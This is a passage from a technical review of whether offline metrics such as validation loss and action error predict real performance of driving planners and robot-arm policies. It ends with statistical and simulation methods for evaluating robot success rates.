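SafeDrive fell furthest, from third to fifth place, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. It had the best NAVSIM results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe distance, but made less progress than the two best methods. Driving a little slowly barely lowers the score in a four-second test. On a whole route, a slow car may miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time, and Bench2Drive can multiply the score by 0.7 for driving too slowly.

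That explanation is plausible but does not fit the data well. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two methods that overtook SafeDrive, made less progress than it did in NAVSIM (82.3 and 81.8, against 84.3). SafeDrive beat both on every part of the score except comfort, on which all the methods were nearly perfect, so reweighting the other parts could not put them in front. The version of the driving score in this comparison also has no penalty for slow driving, counts speed separately and allows more time. SafeDrive may still have been too cautious in CARLA, but nobody has tested this. Its lower rank could also come from differences between real and simulated images, or partly from chance, since the same model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

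Progress was the best single predictor of the driving score (ρ = 0.83), and collision avoidance was the weakest (0.45). All eight methods avoided collisions in 97.8% to 99.5% of NAVSIM scenes, which left little variation to correlate with the score, so the weak correlation does not mean that collisions matter little. A shorter formula, NC × DAC × EP, predicted the ranking as well as the full score did, but so did several other combinations, and eight methods are too few to show which formula is best.

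There are also too few methods to estimate the correlation precisely. A standard approximation gives a range of about 0.5 to almost 1 for the true value. The sample is not random, because developers choose which benchmarks to report. Newer methods also tend to be better on both benchmarks. The methods differ in sensors and network size, and some may have used different versions of a model on the two benchmarks.

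The contrast between -0.14 and 0.90 is hard to interpret because the two comparisons share only three methods and use different versions of the driving score. PDMS ranks those three (UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt) in the same order as the driving score, while distance from the human's path ranks them in the reverse order. This is weak evidence for PDMS, the rule-based score.

### One model family at different sizes

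Prediction error can be a much better guide to driving quality when the compared models differ only in scale. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this at the self-driving company Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained 84 models of one design, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on up to 447,000 hours of human driving. The models received the road layout, the traffic lights and the recent movements of nearby road users rather than camera images, and learned to predict what everyone would do next.

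The prediction loss fell smoothly as the amount of computation for training grew. The researchers then briefly retrained models of different sizes to plan only for the company's own car and let them drive in simulated scenes of 30 seconds, with a new plan every tenth of a second. They counted a scene as a failure if the car collided, or if it got much further or much less far than the human driver had. The number of failures η also fell with the training computation C, approximately as

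$$\eta(C) \;=\; a\,C^{\,b} + K_\eta$$

where b is negative and $K_\eta$ is the number of failures that more computation would not remove. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They point out that earlier studies compared models that differed in design, size and training objective at once, any of which could have hidden the relationship.

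Part of the agreement comes from the definition of failure. Two of its three conditions measure how much the car's progress differs from the human's, and a model trained to predict human driving should do well on them. The study tested only one design, although Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that the relationship does not hold across designs. It also did not vary the training objective, as adversarial training does, so it gives no reason to expect that prediction error would have revealed the crashes of adversarially trained networks in simulated driving.

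Smaller experiments gave mixed results. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), models trained by imitation on more scenes drove better in a closed-loop simulator, but the improvement levelled off at about 20,000 scenes. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested networks that forecast the movements of other road users for a separate planning program. More accurate forecasts did not always lead to better driving, and in some cases versions with up to 86% fewer parameters drove as well as the originals or better. Driving quality also depended on how steady the forecasts were from one moment to the next and how well they suited the planner. A model's size may therefore be a less reliable guide to driving quality when another program turns its predictions into actions.

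A score that ranks two versions of a planner correctly may still not show how much they differ. *DriveMind* (2026) reports that one added component raised a planner's NAVSIM score only from 78.2 to 81.0 but improved its Bench2Drive results substantially more. The component is meant to keep the planner from committing to a decision too early, which does more harm when the planner has to deal with the consequences for the rest of the route.

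## Validation loss and success on robot arms

Every rollout on a real robot arm takes minutes, and a person then has to put the objects back. Developers choosing among dozens of trained policies would rather use a score computed from recorded data. They usually use validation loss, which is the training objective computed on demonstrations kept out of training. Another option is action error, the error in predicting the arm's commands. In driving, prediction error is only a loose guide to performance, partly because errors compound. On robot arms, offline scores have sometimes ranked the worst policy first, and they miss one common failure because it cannot occur in the demonstrations.

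### One task and four kinds of policy

The most detailed evidence from a real arm comes from Cowling's experiments with the green ball and the basket, which compared four kinds of policy. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) outputs 100 joint commands at a time and learns by reducing their average difference from the demonstrator's. Diffusion Policy generates its commands from random noise. Both are trained from scratch except for an image encoder pretrained on ImageNet. SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models pretrained on data from other robots, and Cowling fine-tuned only the part that outputs actions. They use flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion.

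Cowling trained each kind of model on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, with two to four models for each number. Every tested model attempted the same ten arrangements of the balls, with a limit of 30 seconds each. Diffusion Policy appears twice in the results because Cowling also trained it on demonstrations trimmed to remove the idle seconds before the operator moves.

| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
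|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed demonstrations | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Diffusion Policy, original demonstrations | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Each success rate comes from 20 to 50 rollouts of a model trained with a particular recipe, and a different recipe can give a very different rate. When Cowling fine-tuned π0.5 by training only 0.07% of its parameters, the model succeeded in 4 of 110 rollouts, compared with 130 of 200 for the version in the table.

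In the follow-up study, Cowling scored 82 checkpoints (saved versions of a trained network) on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with 930 rollouts. The four kinds of policy have different training objectives, so their losses are not on the same scale. Action error is the common measure:

$$\text{action error} \;=\; \frac{1}{NHJ}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left|\hat a_{n,h,j}-a_{n,h,j}\right|$$

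N is the number of held-out frames, J is the number of joints (six), and H is the number of steps the robot carries out before the policy predicts again. The policy's command is $\hat a$ and the demonstrator's is $a$. H is 100 for ACT, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and 24 for Diffusion Policy. Errors grow as a policy predicts further ahead, which puts ACT at a disadvantage.

### Error as a measure of how much data a policy had

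Within each kind of policy, lower action error went with higher success. But training on more demonstrations improves both, so the two would be correlated even if action error didn't help predict success among checkpoints trained on the same number of demonstrations. To find out how much of the correlation this explains, Cowling simulated the rollouts 5,000 times, giving each checkpoint a chance of success that depended only on its number of demonstrations.

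| Policy | Checkpoints | ρ between error and success | ρ expected from number of demonstrations alone | ρ among checkpoints with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, original | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

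The observed correlation is close to the simulated one in every row. Action error correlated almost perfectly with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations (−0.95 to −0.99), so a developer who knew that number learned little more from it. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, no correlation differed reliably from zero. This test is weak because most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, which leaves a success rate uncertain by about 15 percentage points.

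Loss on the training demonstrations was misleading for comparing policies trained on different amounts of data. Cowling computed it on the 12 demonstrations that every model had seen. A policy trained only on those 12 can nearly memorise them, so it had the lowest loss but also the lowest success. This loss correlated with success at +0.86 for ACT, +0.67 for SmolVLA and +0.51 for π0.5, whereas a useful loss would correlate negatively.

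### A reversed ranking

Developers also want to know which kind of policy to use, but in Cowling's comparison at 200 demonstrations, lower action error went with worse performance. Cowling ranked the five rows of the table by action error and by success, and the two rankings had a correlation of +0.90. Diffusion Policy trained on the original demonstrations had the lowest error in the study and succeeded in 3 of its 110 rollouts.

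With only five policies, 5 of the 120 possible orderings would give a reversal at least this strong, a probability of about 4%. Part of the reversal comes from the different prediction horizons H, since Diffusion Policy predicted 24 steps ahead and ACT predicted 100.

Only SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly on action error, because both predict 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Almost all of this gap came from rollouts in which SmolVLA's arm did not move.

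### Arms that never start

The most common failure in Cowling's experiments was an arm that never left its rest position. This happened in 106 of 110 rollouts with Diffusion Policy trained on the original demonstrations and in 94 of 200 with SmolVLA, but never with ACT or π0.5. Cowling counted an arm as started if one of its joints moved at least 60 degrees. Every arm that started moved at least 108 degrees, and no other arm moved more than 47. When an arm failed to start, its commands also stayed near the rest position, so the motors were following the policy.

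The demonstrations are probably the cause. In each one, the arm rests before the operator moves it, for a median of 2.8 seconds. The correct action in those frames is to stay put, so a policy can learn to keep a resting arm at rest. In a recording, this mistake doesn't affect later frames, which show the arm moving whatever the policy outputs. On the robot, if the arm stays put, the next camera image is almost the same, and the policy again outputs the command to stay.

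Held-out demonstrations cannot show an arm that freezes and never moves again, because the operator always moved in the end. Holding still even lowers the validation loss on idle frames, since it matches what the operator did. Cowling compares this failure to the inertia problem in driving, where a policy trained on data in which stationary cars usually stay stationary fails to set off.

The number of steps a policy predicts may explain which policies freeze. Diffusion Policy predicts 48 steps, or 1.6 seconds, and carries out half of them. For the first frames of most demonstrations, its whole training target is therefore to stay still. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds, so its target usually includes the start of the movement. But this explanation is incomplete, because π0.5 predicts only 50 steps, the same as SmolVLA, and never froze.

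Removing the idle openings raised Diffusion Policy's success rate from 5% (2 of 40 rollouts) to 49% (34 of 70) in four matched combinations of seed and number of demonstrations. Over all numbers of demonstrations, 15 of 150 rollouts with trimmed training data failed to start. The trimmed policies had slightly worse validation scores than the originals, but the held-out frames differed because trimming also removed their idle frames, which are easy to get right. Still, neither set of scores would have led a developer to expect a tenfold rise in success.

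The trimmed and original policies ran on different days, and their seeds did not match at every number of demonstrations. As a check, Cowling retrained one policy on the original data and tested it alongside the trimmed ones, and it failed to start in 9 of 10 rollouts. However, two more models that Cowling trained on the original data, using a running average of the parameters, started in 12 of 20 rollouts, compared with 2 of 20 for their counterparts without averaging. The action error of the averaged models differed from that of their counterparts by at most 1.5%. Two pairs of models are too few to tell whether averaging or luck in training caused the improvement, but in either case the offline score did not reflect a large change in behaviour.

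Lighting also contributed. The operator recorded the demonstrations at about 500 lux, but the main tests took place at 117 to 394 lux. In brighter light, Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2, and SmolVLA started in 36 instead of 32. A held-out set recorded under the same lamps as the training set can't reveal this problem.

How often the robot froze also varied between training runs of the same model. Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations. The four versions' action errors differed by about 1%, but they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts.

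Among rollouts in which SmolVLA's arm moved, action error predicted success well (ρ = −0.81). It was only weakly related to how often the arm started moving (ρ = −0.18). Cowling concludes that held-out error tracks how well a policy does the task once it is moving, and recommends reporting this separately from how often it starts. The conclusion is plausible, but the number of demonstrations could also explain the correlation with success. Success among started rollouts rose from 11% with 12 demonstrations to 71% with 200, and action error closely follows the number of demonstrations.

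Policies for other robots freeze too. Cowling cites an earlier report that OpenVLA froze until its developers removed near-zero actions from the training data. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes policies for robot hands that stall for long periods in the middle of a task, particularly where the expert had paused or moved very little. Those moments often need precision, so removing the pauses from the data may be harder there than at the start of a recording. Cowling proposes, but has not yet run, an offline test for policies that fail to start. It would give each policy the opening frames of the held-out demonstrations, when the arm is at rest, and check whether the policy's commands would move the arm within a second.

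### Why the loss of a diffusion policy rises as its actions improve

Cowling also scored 700 checkpoints saved during training. For ACT, held-out loss and action error both fell slightly and then stayed flat, as expected, since ACT's loss is itself an error in the actions. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, held-out loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint for every number of demonstrations and then rose to between 2 and 5.3 times that value. Over the same period, action error stayed level for small datasets, but with 200 demonstrations it fell by up to 29% for Diffusion Policy and 12% for SmolVLA. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended all these runs after a tenth of the planned training.

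The reason lies in what the loss measures. In diffusion training, the computer takes a demonstrated action sequence $a_0$ and mixes it with random noise ϵ:

$$a_k \;=\; \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\;a_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_k$ sets the noise level. It is close to 1 when there is hardly any noise and close to 0 when there is almost nothing else. The network receives the mixture and the camera images and has to output the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the network's answer $\hat\epsilon$, averaged over all noise levels. Each answer also implies a clean action sequence $\hat a_0$, and substituting it into the mixing formula gives

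$$\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon\|^2 \;=\; \frac{\bar\alpha_k}{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\|a_0-\hat a_0\|^2$$

The loss is therefore an action error whose weight depends on the noise level. The weight is 99 at $\bar\alpha_k$ = 0.99 and 1 at $\bar\alpha_k$ = 0.5.

During long training on a small dataset, a network learns to pull any noisy input towards an action sequence from its training data. On a held-out frame, the demonstrator's true action is usually close to one of those sequences but not identical. If the input is the true action with very little noise, the network should leave it almost unchanged. Instead, it moves the input to the memorised sequence, and the weight of 99 turns that small shift into a large loss. On the robot, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, ending at a memorised sequence that suits the situation and is close to what the demonstrator did. Flow matching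 has a similar objective, in which the network outputs the direction from the noisy sequence back to the clean one.

Cowling takes the idea of memorised sequences from *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025). *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* hypothesises that a diffusion policy works like a lookup table, finding the training image most like the current one and retrieving the actions paired with it. Even when given pictures of cats and dogs, the policy output an action sequence from its training data. This explanation fits Cowling's curves well, though the experiments did not vary memorisation directly.

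Cowling tested only final checkpoints on the robot, so the results do not show whether success rose as the actions improved. For Hugging Face's *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* (2024), researchers trained Diffusion Policy three times to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation and ran 500 rollouts at selected checkpoints. Between 20,000 and 50,000 training steps, validation loss rose from 0.041 to 0.097 while success rose from 40% to 63%. By 90,000 steps, loss had fallen to 0.056 and success to 51%. Action error was no better a guide to success, differing by only about 0.5% between two checkpoints that succeeded 63% and 50% of the time. In a second task, ACT's success rose from 53% to 62% while its validation loss fell by only 2%.

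### Choosing a checkpoint

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss can lead to a much lower success rate. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained policies on human demonstrations of simulated tasks and ran 50 rollouts at regular points in training. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss had a success rate 10% to 100% lower, in relative terms, than the best checkpoint in the same run. Validation loss was lowest between epochs 100 and 300 of runs that lasted 600 or 2,000 epochs, where an epoch is a fixed number of training updates. The best performance came much later.

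A larger validation set did not help. When Mandlekar and colleagues held out 30% of the demonstrations instead of 10%, the best checkpoint for fitting a square nut onto a rod succeeded 80.7% of the time, while the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss succeeded 2.7% of the time. For a task in which two arms hand over a hammer, the rates were 64.0% and 0.7%. The best checkpoint's rate is slightly inflated because it is the highest of many noisy measurements, but that can't account for a gap of 60 to 80 points.

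This result is often cited in a stronger form. Cowling and Hugging Face both give the range as 50 to 100%, and Cowling says the chosen checkpoint could be that much worse on the robot. Mandlekar and colleagues reported 10% to 100%, measured in simulation, and tested only final checkpoints on the real arm.

In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) found the same pattern in π0.5, a current vision-language-action model. They fine-tuned it to move a chess king between two named squares and tested every model in 1,000 simulated trials. With 100 demonstrations, validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 training updates, when no model could do the task. It then more than doubled as success rose to 10%.

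Action error in the chess experiments fell steadily during training, but it did not distinguish good models from bad ones. After about 79,000 updates it was 22 to 24 millimetres for all five dataset sizes, whereas success ranged from 8% to 48%. Action error was a better guide in Cowling's data, where it at least followed the amount of data. The comparison between error and success is slightly unfair, since Kripner and Straka measured error before a final phase of training and success after it. In that phase, the last tenth of training, they lower the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) to zero. With 10,000 demonstrations this raised success from 29% to 60%, so even a checkpoint's success rate before that phase can be a poor guide to the final result. They trained each configuration once and studied one task.

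Offline scores have also agreed with results on a real arm. *Train Offline, Test Online* (Zhou, Dean and colleagues, 2023) presents TOTO, a benchmark in which researchers train policies on a shared dataset and submit them to run on a shared robot arm. The arm scoops or pours materials such as nuts and candies, and the reward is the weight in grams that ends up in the right place. To let users check a policy before submitting it, Zhou and colleagues computed the squared error of joint angles and gripper position on 100 held-out recordings. When they ran four checkpoints of a simple imitation policy on the real arm, reward rose as this error fell. Overtraining was also visible in the error, which had risen after 2,000 passes through the data, while the reward had dropped significantly.

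Four checkpoints would fall into the right order by chance once in 24 tries, so this is modest evidence, and Zhou and colleagues call the metric a sanity check. Agreement may also have been easier because the policy learned to predict actions directly, so its validation error, like ACT's, measured the actions themselves and not the removal of noise. The arm began each trial with the spoon or cup already in its gripper, so it did not have to grasp it, the stage at which many of Cowling's policies failed.

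### Sixty-seven offline metrics and one network plug

In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested 67 metrics computed from recorded data, including validation loss, many forms of action error, the smoothness of the predicted movement, the network's uncertainty and statistics of its image features. They evaluated 281 policies of seven kinds in about 1,700 real trials, in which an arm with a five-fingered hand pulled an RJ45 network plug out of one socket and pushed it into another, a task that takes millimetre precision. To compute the metrics, they replayed each policy on demonstrations kept out of its training, at 50 evenly spaced frames per demonstration, and examined the actions it predicted.

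With 67 metrics, some would match the robot results by chance. Abbas and colleagues therefore accepted a correlation only if it remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, kept its sign when they removed any single policy, and was based on at least ten checkpoints. Five metrics passed, with correlations of −0.70 to −0.80, but only for one group of 21 checkpoints. These were iDP3 insertion policies, which take a 3D point cloud from a depth camera as input. No metric passed for groups that mixed camera-based and point-cloud policies, and none predicted how often a policy picked up the plug.

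All five successful metrics describe the path the policy predicts for the hand: average speed, length, length relative to a reference, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and vibration. They correlate with one another at 0.82 to 0.99, so they amount to a single smoothness score. Policies with jittery predictions hovered and misaligned the plug at the socket. The score can help developers decide which insertion policies within one family to test first.

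A policy that hardly moves can also produce a short, smooth path. None of the 21 checkpoints is known to have had that problem, but a developer who ranked policies like Cowling's by smoothness might well put the nearly motionless ones first.

Validation loss had a correlation of +0.08 with insertion success (p = 0.72). For each kind of policy with a validation set, the loss reached its minimum within 250 passes through the data, then rose or stayed flat. The curves had the same shape for policies that inserted 78% to 100% of the plugs they picked up and for one that inserted 36%. These results come from one task on one robot, and the number of trials varied a lot between policies because the team often stopped testing clear failures after two or three attempts.

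### Scoring only the critical moments

Averaging the validation error over a whole demonstration gives most of the weight to movements that hardly matter. An arm carrying a bottle can lift it slightly higher than the demonstrator did without affecting the outcome, but a small error during the grasp can knock the bottle over. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose computing the error only on the parts of a demonstration that decide success.

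An AI agent that can read images selects these intervals. It scans the whole video of a demonstration, then looks at more closely spaced frames around the start and end of each candidate interval. It gets the same instructions for every task, with no task-specific examples. The instructions define a critical interval as one in which the robot purposefully handles an object, works precisely near a target, or does something visibly difficult or risky. The metric ignores all other frames.

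Two further steps bring the score closer to what happens on the robot. Many robots blend overlapping predictions as they run, so the metric blends them in the same way first. It also allows small differences in timing. If $\hat a_p$ is the policy's blended action for step p and $a_q$ the demonstrator's action at step q, the error at one frame is

$$\ell \;=\; \min_{P}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,q)\in P}\|\hat a_p-a_q\|^2, \qquad |p-q|\le w$$

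Here P is a way of pairing the two sequences in order, and w is the largest allowed shift. Because shifts are allowed, closing the gripper one step early adds little to the loss. The final score is the median of ℓ over all critical frames.

Huang and colleagues tested critical interval error in a simulator with 49 tasks, using 27 checkpoints of vision-language-action models that differed in one respect at a time. A perfect metric would have a correlation (ρ) of −1 with success. Critical interval error had a correlation of −0.87, and plain squared error had one of −0.61.

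| What differed between the checkpoints | Checkpoints | ρ, plain error | ρ, critical interval error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model design | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 |
| Length of training | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Fine-tuning method | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 |
| Size of the part that outputs actions | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Underlying image-and-text model | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

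Each group is too small to interpret on its own, because three checkpoints fall in perfect order by chance one time in six. The overall result is stronger. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest plain error would have given a success rate 42.5 points below the best, whereas choosing by critical interval error would have given the best checkpoint. The second row is surprising because models with more data tended to have higher plain error as well as higher success. In Cowling's results, plain error fell with more data for every policy.

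Most of the gain came from the choice of intervals. Adding only the intervals to plain error moved ρ from −0.61 to −0.78, while blending and timing without them reached only −0.69. Shifting the intervals by up to 40% of their length made little difference, so the agent does not have to find the exact boundaries. To check whether the metric worked only because movements in critical intervals are small, Huang and colleagues also tried rescaling the error by the size of the actions, which helped much less. They used the settings that gave the best correlation on these same checkpoints, so −0.87 may be slightly optimistic.

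Critical interval error's advantage over plain error shrank when the test conditions differed from training. With new backgrounds and table textures, its ρ was −0.66, against −0.68 for plain error. On five tasks absent from training, its ρ was −0.69, against −0.36 for plain error, but the checkpoint it picked was 12 points below the best. Ranking the models was hard by any method because many hardly ever succeeded in these two tests.

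Huang and colleagues compared four diffusion policies on a real arm for each of four tasks, in new environments and with new objects. They ranked the policies by Elo, a rating system from chess, based only on which of two trials went better. For pouring water and arranging a computer mouse, the metric ranked all four policies correctly in three of four tests, while plain error did so in one.

The results were less consistent for folding a towel and unplugging a plug, where different people recorded the training and validation demonstrations. People move differently, so a policy that closely imitates its training demonstrations can still have a large error on someone else's. For unplugging in new environments, the critical interval ranking was in the wrong direction (ρ = +0.40).

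Huang and colleagues also warn that the metric penalises valid solutions the demonstrator did not use, and that it suits short tasks better than long ones that depend on planning or memory. The metric also does not address a policy's failure to start moving. Leaving out the idle frames removes the reward for holding still, but the remaining frames come from the middle of successful demonstrations, where the arm is already moving, so a policy that would never have left its rest position could still score well.

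## Measuring robot success with few trials and with simulators

Offline scores do not reliably predict how well a robot arm will perform, so developers still have to run their policies and count successes. The resulting success rate is far less precise than an accuracy score on an image benchmark, because an image test set has tens of thousands of images and a robot study often has fewer than a hundred rollouts per policy. Researchers have developed statistical methods that need fewer rollouts and simulators that replace most of the real ones.

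### The precision of a success rate

If a policy or an image classifier gets a share p of n independent trials right, the standard error of that score, roughly its typical distance from the true rate, is

$$\mathrm{SE} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a measured score of 80%, this is 0.4 divided by √n.

| Test | Trials | Standard error at 80% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 50,000 | 0.2 points | 79.6% to 80.4% |
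| CIFAR-10 test images | 10,000 | 0.4 points | 79.2% to 80.8% |
| Robot rollouts | 50 | 5.7 points | 66% to 90% |
| Robot rollouts | 10 | 12.6 points | 44% to 97% |

The confidence interval is the range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with the measurement. Eight successes in ten rollouts are consistent with a policy that fails more than half the time and with one that hardly ever fails.

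Comparing two policies takes even more rollouts, because both measured rates are uncertain. Suppose the true success rates are 80% and 85%. Researchers usually want a test that reports a difference between equally good policies at most 5% of the time (5% significance) and detects a real difference 80% of the time (80% power). The number of rollouts each policy then needs is

$$n \;=\; (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{0.80\times 0.20+0.85\times 0.15}{(0.85-0.80)^2} \;\approx\; 900$$

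where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for the two requirements. At two minutes per rollout, including the time to put the objects back, that is 30 hours for each policy. Telling 80% from 90% takes about 200 rollouts per policy, and telling 80% from 55% takes about 50. By the same formula, ImageNet's validation images can separate two networks that differ by only 0.7 points.

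### What published comparisons can show

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies on real robots often have only 10 to 60 trials and often do not report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. If two policies both have a true success rate of 80% and each gets 50 rollouts, their measured rates will differ by 8 points or more over a third of the time. With five such policies, the best and worst measured rates will differ by about 13 points on average. A 10-point lead in a table of robot results is therefore weak evidence unless it comes from several hundred rollouts. Larger gaps can be convincing even with about 50 trials per policy, as when Chen and colleagues more than doubled π0.5's success rate by giving it detailed crops of its camera images.

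This makes it hard to measure how much robustness training lowers a robot's success rate. If a training method protected a policy against attacks but lowered its success from 85% to 80%, a test with 50 rollouts would usually miss the drop. On ImageNet, a five-point drop would be obvious. Noise in the success rates may also explain some of the poor agreement between offline scores and success on robot arms, where Cowling spread 930 rollouts over 82 checkpoints.

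More rollouts reduce only the uncertainty about one trained network under one set of conditions. Cowling's four SmolVLA models were trained on the same demonstrations but froze at very different rates, so a hundred rollouts of one of them would have given little information about the training method.

### Stopping when the evidence suffices

A conventional test fixes the number of trials in advance, so experimenters cannot stop early even if one policy is much better after the first ten. If they ran the test after every trial and stopped at the first significant result, the rate of false positives would rise far above 5%, because each check is another opportunity for one to occur. Sequential tests avoid this problem by using a measure of evidence that experimenters can check as often as they like.

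The test by Snyder and colleagues, called N-SCORE, runs an old and a new policy in pairs of trials and gives each trial a score r between 0 and 1. The evidence X that the new policy is better starts at 1, and each pair multiplies it:

$$X_{n+1} \;=\; X_n\,\big(1+\xi_n\,(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big)$$

Here $r_{1,n}$ is the new policy's score, $r_{0,n}$ is the old policy's, and $\xi_n$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly one pair counts. The method picks $\xi_n$ using only earlier results, to make X grow as fast as possible if the new policy is better. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The experimenter can therefore stop as soon as X reaches 20 and report the difference at 5% significance. With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, eight pairs in a row in which the new policy succeeds and the old one fails would be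 enough to stop, since 1.5⁸ is about 26.

If r records only success or failure, X stays the same whenever both policies fail. But many robot tasks have stages, and a policy that grasps the object and then drops it has done better than one that never reaches it. When r is the share of subtasks completed, this difference also counts as evidence.

Snyder and colleagues applied the test to rollouts from an earlier study of pretrained policies. For each of ten tasks, five simulated and five on real robots, they asked whether a policy with general pretraining beat one trained only on that task.

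| Method | Simulated rollouts | Real rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 2,000 | 500 |
| Best sequential test, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, progress scores | 598 | 286 |

The saving was 70% in simulation, the figure in the paper's abstract, and 43% on real robots, where trials are expensive. On the apple-cutting task, progress scores were enough for a decision after 29 trials per policy, while success-or-failure scores were still not enough after 50. An older sequential method that also accepts progress scores needed 260 rollouts on the real robots, slightly fewer than N-SCORE, so most of the saving there came from the progress scores and early stopping.

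These savings depend on how many trials the earlier study ran and how different its policies were. One task in each group still had no winner when the trials ran out, and two policies at 80% and 85% would still be hard to tell apart. Comparing policies by progress can favor one that succeeds less often. For example, a policy that reliably picks up a cup and then spills it could beat one that completes the task more often but otherwise fails early. The guarantee also assumes that conditions stay the same throughout, which may not hold if the light changes or objects wear out.

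### Pairwise comparisons in RoboArena

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) keeps conditions the same only within each pair of trials. Its evaluators worked at seven universities that all had the DROID setup, a standard robot arm with standard cameras. For each comparison, a central server picks two policies at random. The evaluator arranges any scene, writes any instruction and runs both policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policy is which. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why.

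A ranking comes from the preferences through the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ and sets

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

A policy whose ability is 1 higher than another's wins about 73% of the time. This model treats all comparisons alike, but a task that is easy for both policies gives little evidence about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for task difficulty, which they estimated from the preferences alone.

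The RoboArena experiment ranked seven policies using 612 pairwise comparisons. To check this ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, giving 4,284 rollouts in total, and ranked all seven by average progress. RoboArena's ranking agreed with this reference better than the ranking from a conventional evaluation with 44 rollouts per policy on 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check favours RoboArena because the reference came from the same scenes and evaluators and included the same rollouts. Still, the result is good evidence that a few fixed tasks are a poor sample of what a general-purpose policy has to do.

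Pairwise comparison also combines well with early stopping. Snyder and colleagues recovered the full ranking of four RoboArena policies from 1,420 of their combined total of about 2,560 rollouts. They separated the weakest policy from the others after fewer than 20 of its rollouts.

### Simulators built to resemble real robots

A simulator can run thousands of rollouts without anyone resetting the objects, so chance has little effect on the measured success rate. The remaining error comes from differences between the simulated and the real world, and more rollouts do not reduce it. Policies trained on real camera images may fail in a simulator because its images look different.

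Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, tried to remove the most important differences between simulation and reality without copying a scene exactly. Their system, SIMPLER, replays recorded arm movements in the simulator and adjusts the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm follows the same path. It then adds a photograph of the real background and copies real surface textures onto the simulated objects and arm. Across six checkpoints on three kinds of task with a Google robot, simulated and real success had an average Pearson correlation of 0.92. Using squared action error on held-out demonstrations instead of simulated success gave only 0.31 for the same checkpoints. However, one of the six checkpoints came from the very start of training, and any sensible test would rank it near the bottom.

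SIMPLER also predicted some effects of changed conditions. For two versions of one policy, unfamiliar patterned tabletops lowered success by an average of 25% on the real robot and 24% in simulation, while plain tabletops in new colours lowered it by 4% and 2%. In simulation, a policy called Octo was very sensitive to the appearance of the robot's arm. When Li and colleagues wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo's performance again fell more than a rival policy's.

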